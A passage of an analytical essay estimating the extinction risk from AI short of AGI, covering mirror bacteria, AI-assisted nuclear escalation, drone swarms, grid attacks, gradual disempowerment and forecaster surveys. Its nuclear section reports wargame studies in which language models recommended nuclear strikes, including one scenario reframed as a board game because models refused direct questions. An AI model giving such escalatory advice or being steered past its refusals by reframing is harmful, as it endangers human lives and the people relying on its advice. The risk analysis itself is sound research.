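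For humanity to go extinct, something else would therefore have to reach the isolated survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible route may be pathogens combined with other factors, and he mentions diseases that destroy food sources. Famine would not reach every community that fishes or farms for itself, but it could leave the survivors with fewer ways to recover.

Mirror bacteria could in theory reach them directly. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research toward making such bacteria. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they believed the bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, posing a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

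If they are right, the usual barriers to extinction would be much weaker. Bacteria that lived in soil and water could eventually reach an island that had turned every ship away. Differences between people's immune systems would matter little if none of them recognised the bacteria. Drugs might protect some people, but they could hardly protect the crops and wild plants people depend on. As a faint precedent, scientists blame dozens of presumed amphibian extinctions on a fungus that infects many species.

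Mirror bacteria could also be released without anyone intending harm, if a laboratory made them for ordinary scientific reasons and they escaped. This is an important exception to Vermeer's claim that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the biologists who warned about the danger thought it was probably at least a decade away. Their predictions about its spread rest on theory, because testing them conclusively would be too dangerous. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly in nature, since many nutrients would have the wrong form for them. The warning has had some effect, as several of the scientists who issued it had been working towards mirror life themselves.

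AI's share of this risk is uncertain. Better design models and automated laboratories could make mirror bacteria possible sooner, or let smaller teams create them than could attempt it now. If AI only brought the technology forward by ten years, it would add ten years of exposure to the risk. If people would otherwise have kept to the halt, but AI enabled one careless group to break it, AI would account for nearly all of the risk.

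## Nuclear war and other wars escalated by AI

Unlike mirror bacteria, nuclear weapons already exist, and AI would add to the danger if it made someone more likely to use them. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) surveys how that could happen. It defines a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, which is far short of extinction. The survey is therefore more useful for understanding how AI might start a nuclear war than whether anyone would survive it.

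A state might escalate deliberately because it expects to gain. Maas and colleagues also describe three kinds of unintended escalation. Leaders may act on wrong information, a combination of human and machine failures may set off weapons without a properly informed decision, or a third party may provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

### How AI could help start a nuclear war

The United States and Russia can launch missiles before incoming warheads land, so a false alarm could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. An AI warning system might raise fewer false alarms by comparing many sensors at once, but its developers could not train it on real nuclear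 missile attacks because none has ever happened. They would have to use tests and simulations, and the system might fail on something they had left out.

Any alarm is also much more likely to be false than it looks. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the warning system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years. About 99% of its alarms would then be false, even if it never missed a real attack.

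A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a nearby submarine, so officials have little time to work out what is happening. Maas and colleagues expect AI to speed up conflict and leave less time for decisions. A country might even rush because it wrongly believed that its rival had a fast AI system. Faster analysis could instead give leaders more time to think, but only if they didn't use the minutes they saved to launch sooner.

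Under time pressure, commanders may trust a machine too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system classified friendly aircraft as threats. The crews had only moments to question it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that officials could come to follow a model's advice with so little thought that the model would in effect be making the decisions.

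Better surveillance could tempt a country to strike first. Nuclear powers deter attack partly by hiding some weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, so they can still retaliate. Cheap underwater drones and AI that searches sensor data could make these weapons easier to find. The attacker would need near-perfect results. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only 35% of the time. Even at 99% each, it would fail about one time in ten, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. A sensible government would probably not take that risk in peacetime, but it might in a crisis if it thought the other side was about to attack anyway. The other side might also see drones near its submarines, fear a first strike and launch before the submarines were lost.

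False information could make either side more afraid. During the India-Pakistan fighting in May 2025, a fabricated video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. The video didn't escalate the conflict, and leaders have better sources than social media. A forged order or a false report inside a military network would be more dangerous. Maas and colleagues add that a cyberattack on equipment used for both conventional and nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt the conventional ones. The victim might not learn who was responsible until it was too late.

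### Human control of launch

None of this requires a computer to have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in giving AI that authority, and governments have since made firmer commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law signed the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the human actions needed to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The unwritten understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi is broader because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons.

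*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now promised some form of human control. A North Korean law from 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, though it doesn't mention AI.

These promises cover the final decision, but most of the dangers above arise earlier, in the warnings and advice that leaders receive. The promises also allow a lot of automation. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once officials switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. The system still included a few human operators, so a modern version with AI sensors might satisfy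 a promise of human control.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

In the best-known early study of language models as national decision-makers, Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations per model for each of three starting situations: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack.

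All five models escalated at first, and some runs escalated suddenly for no clear reason. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1–0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The eight countries together took hundreds of actions per simulation, so even with its low rate, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes in simulations that started from calm.

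Small changes to how a language model is used can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think privately about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced it by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result comes from one model and ten runs per setting. It also suggests that an official who wanted aggressive advice could get it just as easily.

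Newer models have not reliably avoided nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a random accident built into the game escalated to all-out war.

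No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint when they gave eight models single questions instead of a long game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, and the researchers collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them less than 2% of the time.

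Part of the gap with Payne comes from counting games instead of answers. His games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest may come from the games themselves, which rewarded winning and let each side's escalation provoke the other. Accidents also made at least one move more aggressive in 86% of the games.

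How a scenario is framed can matter even more than which model is used. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only country with nuclear weapons. The prompt presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A launch guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. When the country was already winning easily, GPT-5.2 still recommended launching in all 30 English runs, although it was one of the models that used nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

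These studies are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. A model that treats nuclear war as a move in a game may behave differently when given real intelligence reports, and a real leader would also hear from generals, diplomats and allies. None of the four studies of nuclear choices since 2024 included human players for comparison. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and others that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. But *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes it as unclear whether models escalate as humans do.

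The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a government that only wants advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An official who asked once would not know about the other answers, and one who wanted support for a strike could keep asking until a model recommended one. Testing can expose such problems but can't rule them out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

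### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

The explosions and fallout would probably leave most people alive. Maas and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans around 1960 and recalled projections of up to 600 million casualties from an American first strike, about a fifth of the world's population at the time. Fallout is deadliest in the first days. By a common rule of thumb, its radiation is about a hundredth as intense two days after an explosion as it was after one hour.

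Nuclear winter could kill far more people. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. The size of the effect depends on how many cities burn, how much fuel they contain, how much of it turns to soot and how much of that soot reaches the stratosphere.

In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used climate and crop models to estimate the famine that would follow a nuclear war. In the smallest war they modelled, India and Pakistan used 100 bombs of roughly Hiroshima size, which put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. In larger wars between the same countries, with 37–47 million tonnes of soot, more than 2 billion would have no food. In the largest war, the United States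 and Russia, with their allies, used 4,400 warheads, which produced 150 million tonnes of soot. More than 5 billion people would starve, in addition to about 360 million killed directly.

The last estimate assumes a very large attack. The two countries had only about 3,400 strategic warheads deployed in 2025, so they would need to use reserves. Xia and colleagues also assumed that international food trade would stop, which is plausible after such a war, and they did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops. Even under these assumptions, roughly a billion people would have food.

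The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 bombs and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that the simulation modeled an area with too little fuel and covered too short a time. In 2020 a group at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the burning area contained.

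Real fires support parts of both positions. In 1991, Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and the effect was mostly local. In the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, up to about a million tonnes of smoke reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. Nobody has observed the fires that hundreds of modern warheads would cause in modern cities.

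Even researchers who take the highest soot estimates seriously generally expect survivors. The southern hemisphere has few likely targets and would cool less, because the oceans hold heat. Australia and New Zealand produce much more food than their people eat, and some people elsewhere could live on fish, stored food and crops that tolerate cold. Most of the soot would fall out within about a decade. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on an earlier model with 150 million tonnes of soot, estimated in 2012 that this scenario had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of killing everyone. RAND's team also expected survivors. Maas and colleagues mention the counterargument that a collapse with survivors could still lead to extinction later, which Oman's guess may not fully allow for.

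How much AI adds to the risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.2% a year without AI, and AI doubles it. At Oman's higher figure of 1 in 10,000, AI would add 0.00002% a year to the risk of extinction, a fiftieth of the hazard in the worked example. If 1% of such wars caused extinction, as in the earlier example of a war over enforcing a ban, AI would add 0.002% a year, twice that hazard. Oman's figure is one scientist's guess, but it seems better supported than the 1%.

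### Swarms of autonomous weapons

AI could also kill people more directly, through weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Maas and colleagues report an estimate by Aguirre that small armed drones could cost $100 each. If half of them killed someone and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Many governments could afford such an attack, and its death toll would be on the scale of Hiroshima's.

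At the same $400 per death, killing everyone would cost about $3.3 trillion, not much more than the world spends on its armed forces in a year. But it would require more than 16 billion drones. Maas and colleagues cite a forecast of 9.6 million consumer drones sold in 2030, and at that rate, making enough drones would take about 1,700 years. Their figures predate most of the war in Ukraine, which has led both sides to make millions of drones a year. Even at 100 million a year, though, making enough would take more than 160 years.

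The cost per death would also rise steeply as fewer people remained, because a family in a forest or a crew in a submarine is harder to target than a crowd in a city. Small drones have short ranges and carry little explosive, and people can hide from them indoors or underground. Unlike pathogens, drones don't copy themselves, so every new attack would need more of them. Alexey Turchin, who has studied this scenario, thinks swarms could become a global catastrophic risk if they became extremely cheap, defences lagged and more advanced AI was delayed. Even then, he considers them unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

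Drone swarms could do more harm by spreading a biological weapon, a possibility that Maas and colleagues say needs more research. Drones could carry a pathogen to islands that had closed their ports, weakening isolation as one of the main protections against a pandemic. The attacker would still have to find the island communities and have a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone there.

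## Gradual damage to institutions and the collapse of civilisation

A pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people directly, but AI might also do slower damage by weakening governments, markets and public trust until civilisation could no longer survive a shock that it would once have survived.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, and then some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which no single emission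 matters much. The accumulative hypothesis matters for AI short of AGI because it doesn't require any one system to be very dangerous. But existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so a permanent collapse that left millions of people alive would also count.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Several harms have been growing for years. Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful deception makes people easier to deceive again. Governments watch their citizens closely and respond to resistance with more surveillance, so people censor themselves and trust officials less. Criminals hijack household devices and use them together to attack power grids and communication networks.

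The economy is also fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, few new ones have replaced them, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. American and Chinese blocs use separate technologies and currencies. Trading programs react to one another so fast that they can magnify a small disturbance.

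In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable markets crash, and protests turn into riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to help restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more mistakes as conditions change. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with each other, regional conflicts grow into wars, and recovery may become impossible.

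The harms make one another worse. A blackout is harder to manage when people don't believe official instructions, and an unemployed family has fewer savings to live on while it lasts. Divided blocs would presumably be slower to lend each other spare equipment and money. Estimating each harm separately and adding up the results would therefore understate the total damage.

This scenario doesn't seem to need AGI, since a world that has automated 40% of jobs is still far from automating almost all of them. It is not a forecast, as Kasirzadeh gives no probability, says that accumulating risks are hard to quantify, and wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations. The scenario also includes small private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. These pathogens are the part of the scenario most able to kill everyone, but they have no role in the final collapse.

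In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real people notice harm and organise against it. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, with the European Union perhaps better able to cushion job losses and China keeping tighter control over deployment. This is a good reason to doubt that institutions would weaken everywhere at the same time, but Jedlička also thinks that serious conflict could develop between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed.

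### Attacks on power grids

The trigger in the scenario has small precedents. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, and engineers restored the supply partly by operating switches by hand. Accidents have caused much larger blackouts. In 2012 a grid failure in India affected areas where more than 600 million people lived, and in April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In both cases operators restored most of the supply within about a day, and society continued to function.

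To cause a longer blackout, attackers would have to destroy equipment as well as switch it off. In a 2007 test, American government engineers showed that this is possible in principle by wrecking a large diesel generator with digital commands alone. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, some customers waited about eleven months for electricity, and researchers estimated that nearly 3,000 more people died in the following months than expected. That was about 0.1% of the population, and the island received outside help. Much less help would be available if three continents lost power at the same time.

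The most pessimistic well-known estimate of deaths from losing the electricity grid comes from William Graham, who chaired an American commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks. In 2008 he told Congress that a prediction of nine in ten Americans dead after a year without the grid was in the right range, though he added that nobody had experienced such a loss. Even that would leave more than 30 million Americans alive. Worldwide, some 700 million people have no electricity at home. They would suffer from the loss of trade and medicine, but a blackout would change their lives less than the lives of people in large cities.

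AI could make it easier to attack many power grids at once. Power companies use different equipment and software, so attackers have to study each grid separately, and AI agents could do much of that work in parallel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some of the necessary skill. Defenders can use similar agents to find weaknesses first, but they may take years to replace old industrial equipment that turns out to be flawed.

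Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI's effect on cybersecurity matters through its effect on relations between states, for example by making one government more afraid of another. They don't treat cyberattacks as a primary risk factor for any existential risk. The history of blackouts supports their view over Kasirzadeh's. An attack on the grid looks more likely to threaten humanity by provoking a nuclear-armed state than by cutting off electricity.

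### Power, information and one causal chain

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use can raise existential risk by shifting power and by degrading information. Power shifts between states when they race to develop AI, and from states to companies when governments struggle to regulate businesses that their citizens rely on. In 2021, for instance, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site in a dispute over a law that would make platforms pay for news. Surveillance shifts power from citizens to the state. AI degrades information when it helps false or divisive claims spread, which can leave voters misinformed and politicians unwilling to compromise on laws against serious dangers.

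They draw these effects as a diagram, with arrows leading from AI to the main sources of existential risk. Surveillance leads only to a stable repressive regime, which would not kill everyone. Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources they consider, so they tentatively rank it as the most important effect. They admit that counting arrows is a speculative way to compare risks.

AI can make pandemics worse through social media. Platforms use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention. Angry and emotional posts do this well, so false claims about a disease can reach a large audience. Some people who believe these claims refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine, so the disease spreads further and kills more people.

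Good evidence links false claims to vaccine refusal. In 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points. AI's role is less certain. In another experiment that year, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. After three months, they found no significant change in political polarisation, and these users had seen more material from untrustworthy sources. The experiment was about politics, and three months may be too short, but it suggests that false claims would still spread widely without AI to rank them.

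The last step, from a worse pandemic to extinction, is much weaker than the others. A small fall in vaccination could cost hundreds of thousands of lives without affecting whether the most isolated communities survive. Many people who had refused a vaccine against a milder disease would probably accept one against a disease that threatened everyone. Distrust would matter more if it delayed border closures on remote islands, where a few days could decide whether the disease arrived.

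### If AI raised another risk by a tenth

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no numbers for their arrows and say that estimating them would be difficult and speculative. A simple calculation can still show which numbers matter. Suppose that AI, through all these indirect routes together, makes extinction from some other cause a tenth more likely. The table applies this increase to several yearly risks already mentioned and compares the results with the 0.001% hazard in the worked example.

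| Other cause, without AI's indirect effect | Its extinction risk per year | Risk AI adds per year | Compared with the 0.001% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, if 1 in 10,000 such wars kills everyone | 0.00002% | 0.000002% | 1/500 |
| All natural causes, at their estimated upper limit | 0.00011% | 0.00001% | about 1/90 |
| Nuclear war, if 1 in 100 such wars kills everyone | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 1/5 |
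| Engineered pandemics, at Ord's 1 in 30 per century | 0.034% | 0.0034% | 3.4 times |

The last result is about 1,700 times the first, although AI raises the risk by the same proportion in both. Assuming that AI raises these risks by half instead of a tenth would multiply every result by only five. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is as a risk factor may therefore mostly be disagreeing about pandemics and nuclear war. The row based on Ord's estimate is also too high here, because his figure isn't limited to extinction and presumably already includes some contribution from AI.

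In every row, AI accounts for one eleventh of the combined risk. If AI were credited with every extinction it contributed to, instead of only the added risk, its share would be eleven times as large. AI could also act at two points in the same chain. If it made a disaster 10% more likely, and also made any such disaster 10% more likely to kill everyone, the risk would rise by 21%. It might equally lower the risk at one of those points, and the net effect could then be close to zero or even beneficial.

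### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions could also stop serving people without collapsing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them content.

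As AI replaces people, institutions depend on them less, and people's influence over those institutions weakens. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more efficiently than people did. Problems can also spread from one institution to another. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to lobby for rules that let it replace more of them. Eventually people may lose control of resources and decisions, perhaps to the point where they can't feed themselves. None of this requires an AI that plots against humanity or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

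Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own needs. Only the absolute form could plausibly lead to extinction. For example, an economy run by machines might use land and energy in ways that left people unable to afford food, and nobody would have the power to change it.

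That outcome requires AI that can do nearly all human work. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines can replace people in almost every function of society, and that workers' share of income falls towards zero. If AI could do only 90% of valuable work, employers would still have to pay people for the rest, and might pay well because everything else had become cheap. Machines that left people with no work worth paying for would count as AGI, even if developers got there in small steps and the work was spread across many systems.

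thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long, but treats it as a danger that remains even in worlds that avoid other disasters, such as failing to align a superintelligence with human values. That also places it mostly after AGI.

A weaker version could happen earlier. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many are less democratic as a result. AI that did half of all work and much of the policing might have a similar effect. But the citizens of oil states haven't died out, and some are among the richest people in the world. Partial replacement therefore seems to make government worse without causing extinction.

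People whose work is still needed can also fight back. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised resistance and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain a revolt. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The Luddites failed to get rid of the machines, but the screenwriters succeeded, largely because studios couldn't yet make films without them. This bargaining power would disappear with AGI, but until then it is a real obstacle to disempowerment.

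### Whether survivors would recover

Most of these chains end in collapse or lasting bad government, with many people still alive. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or an unrecoverable loss. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how one region's COVID-19 outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would kill the last survivors. They also helped scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and companies deliver vaccines within a year.

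Humanity could probably recover from a very small number of people. Conservation biologists have often used a rule of thumb that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its genetic diversity in the long term. Some later studies of many species suggest that a population needs several thousand individuals. But fewer than thirty people settled Pitcairn Island in 1790, and despite a series of murders they had nearly 200 descendants there by 1856. In Tasmania, a population that probably numbered a few thousand lived cut off from other people for about 10,000 years.

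Survivors of a collapse would be more likely to lose skills than to die out. Potters in Britain stopped using the wheel for about three centuries after Roman rule ended there around 410. A modern collapse would leave far more behind, including millions of books, metal already mined, and crops bred over thousands of years. But people have already used up much of the most accessible oil and coal, which could slow a second industrial revolution.

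Even so, a small population might be exposed to other dangers for a long time. If 10,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, they would need about 1,400 years to reach 8 billion. At 0.1%, which is closer to the growth rate before industrialisation, they would need almost 14,000. The estimated upper limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, adds up to 0.16% over the shorter period. If their small numbers made them ten times as vulnerable, the risk would be 1.6% over the shorter period and about 15% over the longer one. Such an extinction would still count as caused by AI if AI had caused the collapse and nobody had built AGI in the meantime.

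If the chance of extinction after such a collapse is 1.6%, AI would have to cause one about every 1,600 years to match the hazard in the worked example, or every 15,000 years if the chance is 15%. Both percentages probably overstate the danger to survivors, because the limit on natural risk already comes from a time when there were few humans. A collapse that left only 10,000 people would be far worse than anything in the evidence on blackouts, misinformation or unemployment.

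Some human-made dangers would fade after a complete collapse. Modern warheads generally rely on tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years, and most pathogens in laboratory freezers would not last long without power. A partial collapse may be more dangerous than a complete one, because desperate governments would still have working missiles and laboratories. This is probably the most likely way for damaged institutions to lead to extinction, but any estimate of the risk from war and engineered pandemics should already include it. Adding it here would count that risk twice.

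## What forecasters say about extinction with and without AGI

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of AI causing human extinction before anyone builds AGI. Forecasters have estimated how likely AGI is to arrive, how likely AI of any kind is to cause extinction, and how much that risk rises if AGI arrives. Combining these estimates gives only an unreliable figure for a world without AGI.

### Whether AGI will arrive

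The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That figure is about twice the 41% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by that date.

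The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

The other 20% covers more than the chance that AGI will never exist. It includes worlds where someone builds AGI after 2100, where AGI costs too much to qualify, where a government keeps it secret, or where half the panel won't call it AGI, much as people already disagree about GPT-6 Astra. The panel's question has no separate answer for "never", whereas *Forecasting Thread*, a 2020 exercise on the timing of existential catastrophe, asked people to record "never" separately from "after 2120".

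The panel's dates give a rough idea of how small the chance that AGI is never built could be. If the panel recognises AGI before 2100, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance of AGI by 2100 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance that AGI still doesn't exist therefore halves between 2065 and 2100, from 40% to 20%. If it kept halving every 35 years, it would be about 3% in 2200. Someone who expects a permanent stop would expect it to level off instead. The panel's answer is compatible with almost any chance of a permanent stop up to 20%, including the 5% in the worked example, but gives no particular support to that figure.

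### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed forecasts of extinction still come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between superforecasters and experts that ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained their reasons and revised their answers in teams. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about years after 2030, it rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts, because it could not wait for the outcomes.

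Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, counting any population below 5,000 as extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

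The tournament's forecasts for 2030 give some evidence about the risk from AI short of AGI, because few participants expected AGI by then. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, according to Hadshar's companion article on timelines. They put the chance of extinction from AI by that year at 0.0001%. Spread over eight years, that is about an eightieth of the yearly hazard in the worked example. The experts' figure of 0.02%, spread the same way, is two and a half times that hazard. But five AI experts gave a median chance of 9% that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. If early AGI had only a 0.2% chance of killing everyone by then, it would account for the experts' entire figure.

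After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Superforecasters then raised their median estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the headline ones because not everyone answered the later survey.

### Working out the risk without AGI

These answers can be combined into a figure for worlds without AGI by 2070. Let *P* be the overall risk of extinction from AI, *A* the chance of AGI by 2070, and *r* the number of times higher the risk is if AGI arrives. The overall risk is an average of the risks with and without AGI, weighted by how likely each case is. If *N* is the risk without AGI, then

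P = A · rP + (1 − A) · N

and therefore

N = P(1 − rA)/(1 − A)

With the headline 0.38%, a fourfold rise and an illustrative 20% chance of AGI, *N* is about 0.1%.

Respondents to the later survey also estimated the chance of AGI, defined as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. They answered a separate question about transformative AI, defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The table applies the formula to the median answers.

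| Group | Development by 2070 | Chance of it | AI extinction risk by 2100 | Extinction risk if it happens | Implied risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AGI | 13% | 0.225% | 1% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters | Transformative AI | 3.8% | 0.225% | 1% | 0.19% |
| AI experts | AGI | 20% | 2% | 6% | 1.0% |
| AI experts | Transformative AI | 15% | 2% | 3% | 1.8% |

The superforecasters' 0.11% works out at about 0.0014% a year, close to the 0.001% in the worked example. This agreement means little, because AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100, and any extinction it caused would be part of the 0.11%. If AGI had a 30% chance of arriving in those decades, and a 0.4% chance of then killing everyone before 2100, that would account for the whole figure. Some participants argued that a catastrophe on this scale would probably require AGI. The derived figures are therefore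 better read as rough upper limits on the probability these groups gave to extinction from weaker AI.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the chance of AGI. If superforecasters had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% instead of 13%, the implied risk without AGI would be zero, and at any higher figure it would be negative. Their answers to other questions suggest that they were not settled on 13%. They gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, although he might use a looser definition. Forecasters who now expect AGI by 2070 can't change only that probability. They would also have to raise their estimate of the overall risk or reduce the difference that AGI makes to it.

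Another flaw is that the survey asked about extinction from *any* cause if AGI arrived, whereas the starting figures cover only AI. This makes little difference to the superforecasters' result, because they thought other causes very unlikely. Subtracting 0.1 percentage points for those causes would raise the implied figure only from 0.11% to 0.12%.

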